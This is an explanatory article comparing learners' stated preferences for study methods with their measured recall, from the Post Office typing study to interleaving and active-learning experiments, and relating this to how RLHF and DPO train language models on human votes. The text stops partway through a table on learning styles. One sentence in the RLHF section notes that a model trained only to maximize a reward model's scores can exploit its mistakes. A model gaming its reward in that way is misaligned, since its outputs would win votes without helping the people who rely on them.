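# What learners say helps them, what improves their recall, and what this means for training language models on user preferences

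## What it means to prefer a study aid and to learn from it

People often prefer study methods that help them remember less than other methods would. Psychologists have documented this gap in experiments since the 1970s. It now also matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers train these models partly on what people say they prefer.

Suppose a student preparing for the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate schools, has to learn that "benevolent" means kind. The student sees two memory aids. One links the word to the sound of "Ben Franklin" and has the student picture Franklin smiling at a crowd. The other links it to "benefit", since a boss who gives employees benefits is kind. The student rates the Franklin aid 5 out of 5 and the benefit aid 3, and picks the Franklin aid as more helpful. Two hundred other students then learn the word, 100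 with each aid, and a week later write down its meaning without seeing the aid. In the Franklin group, 45 get it right, compared with 70 in the benefit group.

The students and their scores are imaginary. The two keywords come from *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (Balepur et al., 2024), which compares students' ratings of such aids with their learning.

The imaginary case needs two hundred extra students because nobody can learn the same word for the first time twice. One person can rate both aids in a minute, but to find out which one works, someone has to split a group of students, wait and then test them. Opinions about study aids are therefore plentiful and quicker to collect than evidence about their effects.

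The rating of 5 and the choice of the Franklin aid are stated preferences, meaning what a person says is better or more helpful, by rating, vote or choice. The 45 and the 70 come from measured outcomes, meaning what people gained, such as words recalled or problems solved. Balepur and colleagues call a stated preference an "expressed preference". They also derive an "observed preference" from measured outcomes by counting the aid that led to better learning as the preferred one, regardless of what anyone said about it.

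A judgment of learning is a learner's prediction of how well he or she will remember something, which is narrower than a preference. Researchers usually ask for it as a probability, as Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2013) explain in *Self-Regulated Learning*. If the student gives herself an 80 percent chance of remembering "benevolent" next week, a test can show whether predictions like hers are too high. A preference is harder to call wrong. She may favour the Franklin aid because it made her laugh, and no test can refute that. But if she was asked which aid would help her learn best, her answer contains a prediction, and a test does bear on it.

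### Performance and learning

A student who gets every flashcard right has learned the words in the everyday sense, but may not have learned them in the stricter sense psychologists use. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as the temporary changes in behaviour or knowledge that can be measured during practice or immediately after it, and learning as the relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer. Retention means keeping knowledge over time, which in *Mental Model of Human Learning* (Pan and Bjork, 2020) means over weeks, months and years. Transfer means applying the knowledge in situations that differ from the ones in training.

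Teachers and researchers can directly observe only a learner's performance during study. They have to infer learning, usually from delayed recall, which is what the learner can retrieve hours, days or longer after studying.

How well someone performs during study can understate or overstate how much they learn. A violinist who keeps practising a piece they can already play without mistakes shows no further improvement, but the extra practice helps them retain it for longer. More important here, some study conditions improve performance quickly but produce little lasting learning.

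In an invented example, a student has two equally hard lists of twenty foreign words and already knows two words on each. One evening she spends the same amount of time on each list. She reads the first list four times, and she reads the second once and then tests herself on it three times. She takes a test without help at the end of practice and another a week later.

| Method | Known before | Correct at the end of practice | Correct a week later |
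|---|---|---|---|
| Reading four times | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| Reading once, self-testing three times | 2 | 13 | 11 |

The student recalls four more words with rereading than with the other method that evening, but four fewer a week later. If asked at the end of practice which method works better, she will probably say rereading. She will have good evidence for that answer, but the evidence is only about performance.

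Instruction is often scored by learning gain, which is the score on an unaided test after instruction minus the score on a matched test before it. Which method has the larger gain can depend on when the later test is given. By the same numbers, rereading yields a gain of 5 and self-testing a gain of 9 when the test comes a week after practice, but the gains are 15 and 11 when it comes at the end of practice. Both versions are called "learning gain", so a reported gain is hard to interpret without knowing how long after the lesson the test took place.

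Bjork and Bjork (2023), in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction*, explain why a study method that looks worse can produce more lasting learning. In their theory, every memory has two strengths. Retrieval strength is how easily a person can recall the memory right now, given the cues present. Storage strength is how well the person has learned it and how firmly it connects to other things in memory. The address of a shop that someone visited for the first time this morning has high retrieval strength and almost no storage strength. The name of a best friend from elementary school, after decades without contact, has high storage strength but low retrieval strength.

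According to the theory, the higher an item's retrieval strength when a learner returns to it, the less storage strength the return adds. Rereading a passage after one minute feels easy because the words are still fresh, but it adds little storage strength. Returning after some forgetting is harder and adds more. The theory also holds that retrieving an item strengthens it more than rereading it does. Nobody can measure storage strength directly, so the theory has to be judged by results on delayed recall.

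### Four ways of studying

Much of the research on learners' preferences concerns three methods and one kind of aid.

Spacing means spreading study of the same material over time. A student with an hour to learn a list of words might study it for fifteen minutes on each of four days. Studying for the whole hour on one evening is called massing.

Interleaving means mixing topics instead of finishing one before starting the next. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a swimmer with one hour to train three strokes. The swimmer can block the hour into twenty minutes per stroke, or interleave by practising each stroke for ten minutes and then repeating the cycle. Interleaving also adds some spacing, because the swimmer practises the other two strokes between the two turns at each one.

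Retrieval practice means testing oneself instead of rereading. Bjork and colleagues give the example of the inflatable life vest on an aeroplane. Putting on, fastening and inflating the vest once would help a frequent flier more in an emergency than all the demonstrations they have sat through.

A keyword mnemonic is a memory aid that links a new word to a simpler, similar-sounding word, the keyword, and explains the link, like the "benefit" aid for "benevolent". The learner uses the sound to recall the keyword and the explanation to get from the keyword to the meaning.

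Bjork and colleagues count spacing, interleaving and self-testing among the "desirable difficulties", conditions that lower performance during practice and often raise later retention. Bjork and Bjork stress that many difficulties are undesirable, and that even a useful one stops helping when the learner lacks the background to cope with it. Self-testing, for example, does little for a beginner who cannot recall any of the material.

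Unlike spacing, which is something a learner does, a keyword mnemonic is a piece of text that someone else can supply. Language models can now supply such mnemonics, so it matters how a model came to write one kind of aid rather than another.

### How preferences train a language model

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. After its first training, on a very large body of text, it tends to continue what a user types instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further on examples of questions with good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model to produce outputs that people, or a second model used in their place, score highly. The account below follows Lambert's (2025) textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

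Training on preferences starts with a pairwise comparison, in which a person reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. For example, the prompt might ask for help in remembering "benevolent", and the model might write the Franklin aid and the benefit aid. The person may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user whose chatbot showed two replies. Some developers also ask how much better the preferred output is, on a scale of five or eight points, but they commonly reduce the answer to one "chosen" and one "rejected" output.

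Comparisons are popular because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert cautions that the chosen output only has to beat the alternative shown, so the comparison would produce a winner even if both memory aids were useless.

Training needs scores for far more outputs than people could ever compare by hand. So developers use the collected choices to train a reward model, which predicts which outputs people prefer. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an output into a single number, written r. The link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

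P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose the reward model gives the Franklin aid (A) a score of 1.5 and the benefit aid (B) a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that people will choose the Franklin aid is 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73. Equal scores would give 0.50, and a difference of 2 would give 0.88. Adding ten points to every score would not change these predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

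Developers train the reward model by penalising it for each comparison. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual choice. If the person chose the Franklin aid, the penalty is −ln(0.73), about 0.31. If the person chose the benefit aid, it is −ln(0.27), about 1.31. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model to lower the average penalty over many thousands of comparisons. The resulting scores reflect only how often people choose one thing over another, and the calculation does not use the results of 45 and 70 from the recall test a week later.

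In the last step, the update, the language model writes outputs for a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model is only a proxy and a language model trained solely to maximize its scores can exploit its mistakes. In the example, the language model would then write more aids of the Franklin kind.

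Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular shortcut that learns from the same human choices without a separate reward model. It trains directly on the chosen and rejected outputs, raising the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one and measuring both against the starting model. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but replaces r with a quantity that depends on how much more likely the output has become since training began.

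### Can people tell what helps them?

The formula simplifies human preferences. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), it limits RLHF to transitive preferences that a single score can express. Transitive means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Lambert notes that people's preferences change, even during one labelling session, and that the way the options are displayed on screen can affect which one they choose.

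Those worries concern how accurately a reward model's scores capture what people prefer. Even if the model predicted every vote correctly, developers who treat a high-scoring output as more helpful would still be assuming that people can tell which output helps them.

For some outputs, that is nearly harmless. One of Lambert's examples is a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. There is no correct answer, and a reader who enjoys the poem has already had most of what it can offer. For a mathematics problem, developers can often bypass opinion and reward the model when a program confirms the answer, a method now used alongside RLHF to train leading models. A memory aid falls between these cases because it either works or doesn't, but the evidence doesn't exist yet when the person votes. An annotator who compares the Franklin aid with the benefit aid decides after a minute or so of reading,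 before any practice and before a week in which to forget.

How much this matters depends on whether people's mistakes are random or shared. If each annotator has some sense of what works and errs at random, the errors largely cancel over many comparisons. The gaps between scores shrink, but the better aid still comes out ahead. But if most people favour the vivid aid whose effect fades within a week, the reward model will score that aid higher, and collecting more votes will only make that ranking more certain.

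## 1978 to 2009: experiments in which learners favoured the less effective method

Learners make shared mistakes about how to study, and an early example comes from the British Post Office. In the 1970s, the Post Office was replacing hand sorting with machines that could not read handwriting, so it expected to teach about 10,000 postal workers to type. In 1978, the psychologists Alan Baddeley and D. J. A. Longman published a comparison of four training schedules.

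### Typing lessons and word lists

*Spaced Practice for Skill Learning* (Nebel, 2018) describes an experiment with 72 postal workers in four groups. One group trained for an hour a day. Two groups trained for two hours a day, one in a single session and the other in two one-hour sessions. The fourth group trained for four hours a day, in two two-hour sessions. All the groups received the same pay for their training.

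The men on one hour a day needed the fewest hours of practice to learn the keyboard. According to Nebel, the slowest of them needed two fewer hours than the fastest man on four hours a day. The one-hour group also typed more correct keystrokes per minute. Later accounts differ on the total hours of training. Nebel gives 60 hours for every group, while Mempowered, a website on memory research, reports that the one-hour group learned as much in 55 hours as the four-hour group did in 80. In both accounts, the one-hour group did better than the four-hour group.

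Baddeley and Longman retested the men one, three or nine months later. The men had lost about 30 percent of their speed, and the four-hour group again did worst.

The men's opinions contradicted these results. Simon and Bjork (2001) recount in *Metacognition in Motor Learning* that the one-hour group was the least satisfied with its schedule, and some of its members said they would refuse to train that way again. The four-hour group was the most satisfied, and most of its members would have chosen the same schedule again.

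Some of this dissatisfaction was reasonable. The Emotional Learner, a blog on psychology and teaching, reports that the one-hour group believed it was learning more slowly, and measured in days, it was. On Mempowered's figures, the group needed 55 training days to reach a level that the four-hour group reached in 20. Someone who wants to finish the course this month can sensibly prefer four hours a day, even though it takes 25 more hours of practice. The men were mistaken only if they thought that each hour was teaching them less. Each man had also tried only one schedule, so his rating was not a comparison of the two.

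Two years later, Zechmeister and Shaughnessy had people study lists in which some words appeared twice, either immediately or after three to five other words (summarised in Will at Work Learning's *Research Review*, 2005). For some of the words, the learners rated how likely they were to recall them later. They were more confident about the words repeated immediately, but recalled only 49 percent of those, compared with 62 percent of the words repeated after a gap.

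Impatience cannot explain these ratings, because nobody had to sit through a longer course. The learners could tell fairly well which words they would remember. They recalled 66 percent of the words they had rated most likely to stick and 35 percent of those they had rated least likely. But they got the effect of the repetition schedule backwards.

### Predictions for the next day and the next week

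Simon and Bjork tested whether people make the same mistake when learning movements. They had 48 undergraduates learn three patterns on a computer's number pad. Each pattern was a sequence of five keys with a target time, for example 9-5-1-2-3 in 900 milliseconds. The other two had targets of 1,200 and 1,500 milliseconds. After each attempt, the screen showed by how much the student had been too fast or too slow.

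Half the students practised in blocks, completing 30 correct trials of one pattern before starting the next. The other half did the same number of trials with the three patterns interleaved in an irregular order. After every fifth correct trial of a pattern, students predicted how close they would come to its target time on a test the next day if they had no more practice. On that test they saw which keys to press, but had to remember the target time and received no feedback on their timing.

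Simon and Bjork expressed the predictions and the results as a percentage of the target time, so lower numbers are better.

| Average error | Blocked practice | Interleaved practice |
|---|---|---|
| During practice | 5.7% | 8.9% |
| Predicted for the test, during practice | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| Predicted for the test, just before it | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| On the test, 24 hours later | 19.7% | 10.8% |

With a target of 1,200 milliseconds, an average student from the blocked group would have expected, just before the test, to miss by about 98 milliseconds, but would have missed by about 236. An average student from the interleaved group would have expected to miss by 142 and missed by 130.

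The blocked group had some warning that its advantage might not last. Its lead shrank during practice and was no longer statistically significant in the second half of the session, yet the gap between the two groups' predictions stayed the same. On the second day, before making their last prediction, all the students tried to draw the patterns and write down the target times. The blocked group got 17 percent of the patterns and 43 percent of the times right, compared with 50 and 83 percent in the interleaved group. The blocked students still predicted a smaller error than the interleaved students did. Simon and Bjork suggest that the blocked students may have been repeating their predictions from the day before.

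The reversal appeared in students' judgments of learning but not in their opinions about the schedules. At the end, students rated how effective their practice schedule had been, and Simon and Bjork found nothing of interest in those ratings.

Researchers had once made much the same mistake as the blocked group. *Contextual interference* (Lee and Simon, 2004) describes a 1919 experiment in which Pyle had people sort decks of 150 numbered cards into 30 compartments. One group used the same arrangement for 15 days and a second for the next 15. The other group switched between the two arrangements every day. The switching group was slower on almost every day, and Pyle concluded that it is better to form one habit first and then the other, but had compared the groups only while they were practising.

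In 1979 Shea and Morgan added later tests. People had to pick up a tennis ball, knock over three of six small wooden barriers and put the ball back, all as quickly as possible. They practised three versions of the task, each with a different set of barriers to knock over. Those who practised one version at a time (blocking) improved faster, but those who mixed the versions did better on tests ten minutes and ten days after practice. Lee and Simon note that later experiments on movement skills sometimes found little or no benefit from mixing, but rarely found a lasting advantage for blocking.

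Learners do not always expect concentrated practice to work better. In *Distribution of practice and metacognition in learning and long-term retention* (2004), people who spread out their golf putting practice putted better, both during practice and afterwards, than people who concentrated it. They also correctly predicted that they would retain more.

In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) used material closer to schoolwork. They took two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters, from a preparation book for an English exam. They divided each passage into 30 ideas and scored students by how many they wrote down from memory.

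In the first of their two experiments, 120 undergraduates read one passage twice. They read another passage once and then wrote down as much of it as they could remember, without being told what they had missed. Each reading or recall period lasted seven minutes. Students who took the final test five minutes later recalled 81 percent of the passage they had reread and 75 percent of the one they had tested themselves on. Those who took it after two days recalled 54 percent of the reread passage and 68 percent of the self-tested one. After a week the figures were 42 and 56 percent, so students remembered about as much a week after self-testing as they did two days after rereading.

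Roediger and Karpicke added predictions in the second experiment. They divided 180 undergraduates into three groups, and each student learned one passage over four periods. After the last period, the students rated how well they would remember the passage in a week, from 1 (not very well) to 7 (very well). Half of each group took the final test after five minutes, and the other half took it after a week.

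| What students did in the four periods | Times they read the passage | Rating of their future memory | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read in all four | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, tested themselves in one | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, tested themselves in three | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The students who only read were the most confident and remembered the least a week later. Both other groups clearly recalled more, and the differences between those two, in ratings and in recall after a week, are small enough to be chance. A rating of 4.8 does not correspond to any percentage recalled, so the ratings show that the groups' expectations were in the wrong order, but not whether any group expected to remember more than it did.

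Enjoyment does not explain the readers' confidence. Compared with the students who tested themselves three times, they expected to remember the passage better but found it less interesting. Their average rating for interest was 3.8 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for the students who tested themselves.

A weakness of the second experiment is that the groups spent different amounts of time on the passage. Reading periods lasted five minutes and tests ten, so the students with three tests spent 35 minutes on it, while those who only read spent 20. But in the first experiment the time was equal, and the students who tested themselves still scored 14 points higher after a week. The extra time may have widened the gap in the second experiment without creating it.

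Learners' predictions can also be wrong without favouring the less effective method. *Spaced Repetition for Efficient Learning*, an online review of research on spacing and testing, describes another experiment by Karpicke and Roediger, on Swahili vocabulary. Students predicted on average that they would remember half the words. A week later, those who had tested themselves remembered about 80 percent and the others about 35 percent.

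### Asking learners to compare two methods

Most of the learners who gave these ratings and predictions had used only one method. In *Learning Concepts and Categories*, Kornell and Bjork (2008) had students try two methods and then asked which had helped them more. This is closer to what happens when a person sees two outputs of a language model and votes on them.

In the main experiment, 120 undergraduates had to learn the styles of 12 landscape painters. They saw six paintings by each artist for three seconds apiece, with the artist's name underneath. The six paintings came one after another for half the artists and were mixed with other artists' paintings for the rest. The students then counted backwards for 15 seconds and took a test on 48 paintings they had not seen. They picked the artist of each painting from a list, and the screen showed the right answer after each choice.

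Kornell and Bjork themselves expected blocking to work better. Seeing six paintings by the same artist in a row should make it easier to notice what they have in common. If other artists' paintings come in between, the viewer may forget what was characteristic of an artist before seeing that artist's next painting.

They were wrong. On the first 12 test paintings, students named the right artist 61 percent of the time for artists they had studied in mixed order, and 35 percent of the time for artists they had studied in blocks. These first answers are the fairest comparison because the feedback on them served as an extra lesson for later ones. Kornell and Bjork repeated the experiment with 72 other students, who each studied the paintings either all in mixed order or all in blocks, and the results were nearly the same, at 59 and 36 percent.

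After the test, the students in the main experiment learned the names of the two methods and said which had helped them learn more. Mixing had worked better for 78 percent of them. By coincidence, 78 percent also said that blocking had been as good as mixing or better. So at least 56 percent of the students did better with mixing but said that blocking had been as good or better.

The test did not correct the students, even though they had just seen which of their answers were right. Kornell and Bjork suspected that students no longer knew which artists had been mixed and which blocked, and checked this with 28 of them. The students remembered the order correctly for 74 percent of the mixed artists but only 55 percent of the blocked ones, about as good as guessing. A student who had done badly on the blocked artists could easily have failed to connect this with blocking.

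The test also required students to remember names, so blocking might have taught them the styles better while mixing only helped them attach the right name. Kornell and Bjork therefore gave 80 new students a test without names, in which they only had to say whether each painting was by an artist they had studied. The students recognised 77 percent of the new works by artists from the mixed condition and 67 percent of those by artists from the blocked condition, and they wrongly accepted unfamiliar artists about equally often in both. Yet 64 of the 80 said blocking had worked better, eight said the methods were about the same, and eight favoured mixing.

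Forgetting over days does not explain this reversal, because mixing already gave better results on a test that began 15 seconds after the last painting. The students also had no scores from the study phase to mislead them. They judged by what studying had been like, and the later test did not change their minds.

Kornell found a similar disagreement in 2009 when students learned GRE vocabulary from flashcards. In a passage that *Spaced Repetition for Efficient Learning* quotes, he reports that spacing worked better than massing for 90 percent of the participants, but 72 percent believed after the first study session that massing had worked better. If both figures describe the same people, at least 62 percent were wrong about which method worked better for them. These participants had to think massing was better to be counted, whereas the count of painting students included anyone who thought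 it was at least as good as spacing.

Outside the laboratory, students may have little to correct such beliefs. In two surveys that Bjork and colleagues cite, about 65 to 80 percent of college students said nobody had taught them to study the way they do. Experience on the job can also mislead people about their own abilities. Simon and Bjork describe a study of junior doctors who felt more confident about resuscitating patients the more cardiac arrests they had attended, although their skill had not improved to match.

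### Methods and single memory aids

In the experiments with typing, word lists, keystrokes, prose, paintings and flashcards, learners gave the better rating or prediction to the method that left them with the lower score. These experiments are not a random sample, though, and the golf study shows that learners do not always favour the less effective method. The experiments also measured different things. The postmen reported how satisfied they were, and the students who learned keystrokes or prose passages predicted how well they would remember them. Only the students who studied paintings or flashcards said which of two methods had worked better, which is the judgement most like the votes that developers collect.

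Nearly all these judgments were about ways of organising study, whose effects build up over many items. A keyword mnemonic is a single short text, so a learner can read all of it and check whether the keyword sounds like the new word and whether the explanation leads to the right meaning. Someone who is wrong about spacing could therefore still be good at picking the better of two mnemonics.

The closest early precedent is a 1984 experiment in which Pressley, Levin and Ghatala had adults and children choose between the keyword method and a weaker method, before and after a test. But the participants chose between methods rather than between two keywords for the same word.

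Zechmeister and Shaughnessy collected ratings of single items, and the words that their learners rated highest were the ones they recalled most often. But some words are easier to remember than others however one studies them, and a learner who notices this can make good predictions without knowing anything about study methods. An annotator who compares two memory aids for "benevolent" has to judge what each aid adds, because the word is the same in both. The learners in the 1980 study had to make a similar judgement about what a delayed repetition added, and they got it wrong.

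## 1991 to 2025: why learners misjudge, and when they judge well

People may judge single words well but repetition schedules badly because they cannot observe how strong a memory is and have to infer it. *Perceiving effort as poor learning* (Kirk-Johnson, Galla and Fraundorf, 2019) summarises the psychologist Asher Koriat's 1997 account, in which people judge their memory from cues, which can be anything they notice about the material or themselves. A student preparing for a chemistry exam may notice how quickly a formula comes to mind, whether her answers match those in the back of the book, and what grades she got the last time she studied this way. The accuracy of her judgment depends on how well the cues she uses predict later recall.

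### How easy the material feels

One such cue is fluency, meaning how easily a person can read, hear or recall something. It is often useful. To show that it can also mislead, an experimenter has to change how easy the material feels without changing how well people remember it.

Rhodes and Castel varied the size of print in a 2008 study. People expected to remember words in large type better than words in small type, but size made little difference to their recall. It is less clear that fluency explains their expectation. Kirk-Johnson and colleagues point out that researchers have often assumed, without asking participants, that small print feels harder, and people might simply believe that words in large type are easier to remember.

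*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) describes another experiment, from 2013, in which students watched a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or one who avoided eye contact, spoke unclearly and lacked flow. Students who saw the less fluent lecturer thought they would remember less, but they recalled just as much as the others.

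In both experiments, the version that felt easier was no worse for memory. These results explain why someone might be too confident, but not why someone would favour a less effective method. Ease can explain that preference only when it comes from something that also weakens learning. Rereading, for example, is easy because the learner doesn't have to recall anything, but recalling would have helped.

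Material can also seem easy because the answer is in view. *On the Difficulty of Mending Metacognitive Illusions* (Yan, Bjork and Bjork, 2016) describes an experiment in which people saw word pairs such as "lamp–light" and "light–lamp" and predicted how well they would recall the second word when later shown only the first. "Lamp" brings "light" to mind at once, but "light" could lead to many other words, so "light–lamp" is much harder. People predicted about the same recall for both because they could see the answer while predicting. Readers of a keyword mnemonic are in the same position, since the text includes the meaning they will later have to recall.

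### Taking effort for failure

Kirk-Johnson and colleagues propose a more specific explanation for why learners turn down methods that work. According to their misinterpreted-effort hypothesis, learners who find a method hard conclude that it isn't working and drop it. One rival explanation is that learners know the harder method works but avoid it to save effort. Another is that effort doesn't affect their choice, and they choose out of habit or because of what they have heard about studying.

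In the first of four studies, 89 adults recruited online learned to tell families of birds apart from photographs. They studied three families in blocks and three others interleaved. After each method, they rated how much mental effort it had taken and how well they had learned, on scales from 1 to 6. Then they said which method they would use to learn more birds, and 68 percent chose blocking. On average, they had rated interleaving slightly more effortful (2.86 against 2.63) and slightly less effective (3.53 against 3.74), though the difference in effectiveness could be due to chance.

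Kirk-Johnson and colleagues used mediation analysis to find out why individuals chose as they did. This method splits the link between effort and choice into two paths. For each person, they calculated how much more effortful and how much more effective interleaving had felt than blocking. They then estimated how strongly extra effort went with a lower rating for learning, and how strongly a lower rating went with rejecting interleaving among people who reported the same effort. Multiplying these two estimates gives the indirect path, which the misinterpreted-effort hypothesis predicts. Any remaining link between effort and choice is the direct path, which would suggest that people avoid effort for its own sake.

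In the bird study, each extra point of effort roughly halved the odds of choosing interleaving through the indirect path. Someone otherwise equally likely to choose either method would then have about a one in three chance of choosing interleaving. The direct path was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

The pattern recurred with self-testing. Another 89 adults read texts about the Great Barrier Reef and about pterosaurs. They reviewed 15 facts from each text, either by reading complete sentences or filling in a missing word from memory. For a third text, 69 percent chose to read the sentences. The indirect path appeared again, even after the researchers controlled for how many blanks each person had filled in correctly. It also appeared in a third study with 80 students.

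Some people do seem to avoid effort for its own sake. In the first two studies, when participants compared the two methods side by side at the end instead of rating each one straight after using it, perceived effort also predicted their choice separately from how much they thought they had learned. When students in the third study were asked why they had chosen their method, about 68 percent mentioned learning and 19 percent mentioned ease. To check whether the questionnaires had influenced people's choices, a fourth study had 57 students choose a method without rating anything, and 77 percent chose to reread.

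The analysis rests on correlations, since nobody changed how effortful a method felt while keeping everything else the same. A bigger problem is the word "misinterpreted", which implies that the effortful method worked better. In the bird study, people improved by 24 percentage points with interleaving and 23 with blocking. In the third study, students took a test two days later and recalled 8.3 of 15 facts from the text they had to reread and 7.7 from the text they had to test themselves on. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that self-testing worked better.

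When students chose how to study a text, those who tested themselves recalled 8.0 facts from it and those who reread it recalled 6.4. But the students who chose self-testing may have been better at remembering such texts anyway. Kirk-Johnson and colleagues suspect that the assigned texts were too hard. Students had filled in only 54 percent of the blanks, and a meta-analysis the researchers cite suggests that self-testing without corrections may not help people who get less than half right. In their own study, the more blanks a student filled in, the more self-testing helped compared with rereading. So a student who filled in few blanks and decided that self-testing wasn't working may have been right.

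So the studies are good evidence that people judge a method by how hard it feels and choose accordingly, but they don't show that the participants chose badly.

### Physics students and medical students

Deslauriers and colleagues measured both how much students thought they had learned and how much they had actually learned, with 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week of term, they randomly divided each course into two groups for a class on static equilibrium and a class on fluids. Each student had one class as a lecture and the other as an active class.

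In the lecture, the instructor solved sample problems while students listened and filled in the answers on a handout. In the active class, students first tried to solve the same problems in small groups, and the instructor then gave the same solutions. Both classes used the same slides and handouts, and each instructor taught one class in each style. After each class, students filled in a survey and took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The person who wrote the test had seen only a list of what the class was meant to teach.

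Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but their "feeling of learning" was 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average student in the active class scored higher than about 68 percent of those in the lecture, but reported a weaker feeling of learning than about 71 percent of them.

The measure of feeling of learning combined answers to four questions, some of which were about enjoyment and wanting other courses taught the same way. But the result was virtually the same when the researchers used only the statement "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". Students took the test straight after the class, so it measured performance and gives no evidence about retention. As in the painting experiments, the mismatch between feeling and score did not depend on forgetting.

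Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed 17 of the students. Fifteen found the active class disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 described frustration and confusion. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. These answers fit the explanations based on fluency and effort. The researchers also treat agreement that "the instructor was effective at teaching" as a measure of fluency, and students who agreed felt that they had learned about half a standard deviation more. This evidence is weaker, because calling a teacher effective is close to saying that one has learned something, so the two answers would probably be correlated anyway.

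Students' feelings corresponded somewhat more closely to their scores if they had done better on a test of basic mechanics before the course. This suggests that beginners, who have the most to gain from a good method, are the least able to recognise one.

Survey data from ordinary teaching point the same way. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 77 percent of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5 percent in classes with a lot of it. The students were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the classes could be responsible.

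However, active teaching does not always feel worse. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, ran a very similar experiment with 146 second-year medical students, who learned about high blood pressure one day and reading electrocardiograms the next. After the active session, the students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations higher.

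There are at least two possible reasons for the difference. The medical students spent only a minute or two discussing each multiple-choice question before the instructor explained the answer, so they may have struggled less than the Harvard physics students. They had also done team-based learning in their first year, whereas the Harvard students were used to mostly lectures. Deslauriers and colleagues thought unfamiliarity was part of the problem. In a later course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start explaining that feelings of learning can mislead. By the end of term, over 65 percent of students said they had come to think better of active learning, but no comparison group had gone without the talk.

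Even the medical students' feeling of learning did not closely match how much they learned. Those in the upper half of the class by first-year grades gained only 0.05 standard deviations on the test from the active session, which could easily be chance, yet their feeling of learning rose by 0.48. They apparently liked the better method for some reason other than noticing that it helped them learn.

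### Beliefs that survive the results

Learners also have opinions about how to study before they begin. In a survey that Yan and colleagues cite, students read a description of the painting experiment and predicted which order would work better. Fewer than 7 percent correctly chose interleaving. None had looked at paintings for the experiment, so the ease of studying in blocks cannot explain their answers. Yan and colleagues suspect that the answers reflect schooling, since courses, textbooks and training sessions usually finish one topic before starting the next.

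To separate such beliefs from fluency, they repeated the painting experiment and asked for judgments at different moments. In one version, 109 students rated how likely they were to recognise a new work by an artist, from 0 to 100, after seeing that artist's third and sixth paintings. After three paintings, ratings averaged 62 for blocked artists and 52 for interleaved ones. After six, the averages were 71 and 68, so most of the gap had closed. On the test, students identified 42 percent of the new paintings by blocked artists and 63 percent of those by interleaved artists.

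In another version, 43 adults gave their ratings only after seeing all the paintings. They looked at one new painting by each artist and rated how well they would recognise others by that artist. This time they correctly rated the interleaved artists higher, at 69 compared with 60 for the blocked artists.

People in both versions then took the test and said which schedule had been more effective. Seventy-two percent chose blocking and 13 percent chose interleaving. Of the 100 people who had done better with interleaving, 75 said blocking was more effective. So those who rated the artists at the end had known, on average, which artists they had learned better, but most still credited the wrong schedule.

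One reason, as in the original experiment, is that they did not always remember how they had studied each artist. They got this right for 76 percent of the interleaved artists and 62 percent of the blocked ones. When they felt unsure about a blocked artist, they tended to think that artist had been interleaved, as if anything difficult must have been. That last result comes from only 27 people, and Yan and colleagues advise caution about it.

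In the next experiment, 75 adults took the test, and the researchers then told them how many paintings they had identified correctly under each schedule. Ten had equal scores. The others gave the main reason they had done better with one schedule.

| Main reason given | 20 people who did better with blocking | 45 people who did better with interleaving |
|---|---|---|
| That schedule was more effective | 60% | 36% |
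| Those artists were easier | 15% | 44% |
| Lucky guesses | 25% | 16% |
| Another reason | 0% | 4% |

The researchers had sorted the artists into two sets of equal difficulty and swapped the sets between schedules, so neither schedule had easier artists. People accepted a result when it agreed with what they already believed and otherwise found another explanation for it.

This is more defensible than it looks, because a single test with 24 paintings for each schedule is weak evidence, and someone who has studied one topic at a time for years can reasonably suspect luck. The scores did have some effect. Of the 45 people who had done better with interleaving, 23 said they would use interleaving to teach an art class, compared with one of the 20 who had done better with blocking.

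In further experiments, Yan and colleagues explained to people why blocking feels better than it is, or drew their attention to the link between schedule and score. Each approach alone changed few minds. Most people came to favour interleaving only when the researchers combined the explanation with separate phases for the two schedules, so that people could see which schedule produced which score. Yan and colleagues also found that people were eager to believe that what helps others learn would not help them.

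### Learning styles

The most popular version of that belief is learning styles, the idea that some people learn best from pictures, others from words, and so on. *Study smart*, a paper on training students to study more effectively, calls this a myth that is still widespread among students and teachers.

People have favourite formats, but it is disputed whether they learn more when teaching matches their style. In 2008, Pashler and colleagues described the experiment needed to test this. Researchers must sort learners by style, randomly assign the members of each group to different formats, then give everyone the same test. The results support the claim only if the format that works best for one group differs from the one that works best for another.

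These invented scores show the difference between a result that passes and one that fails:

| | Taught with pictures | Taught with words |
|---|---|---|
| Passes: visual learners | 70 | 60 |
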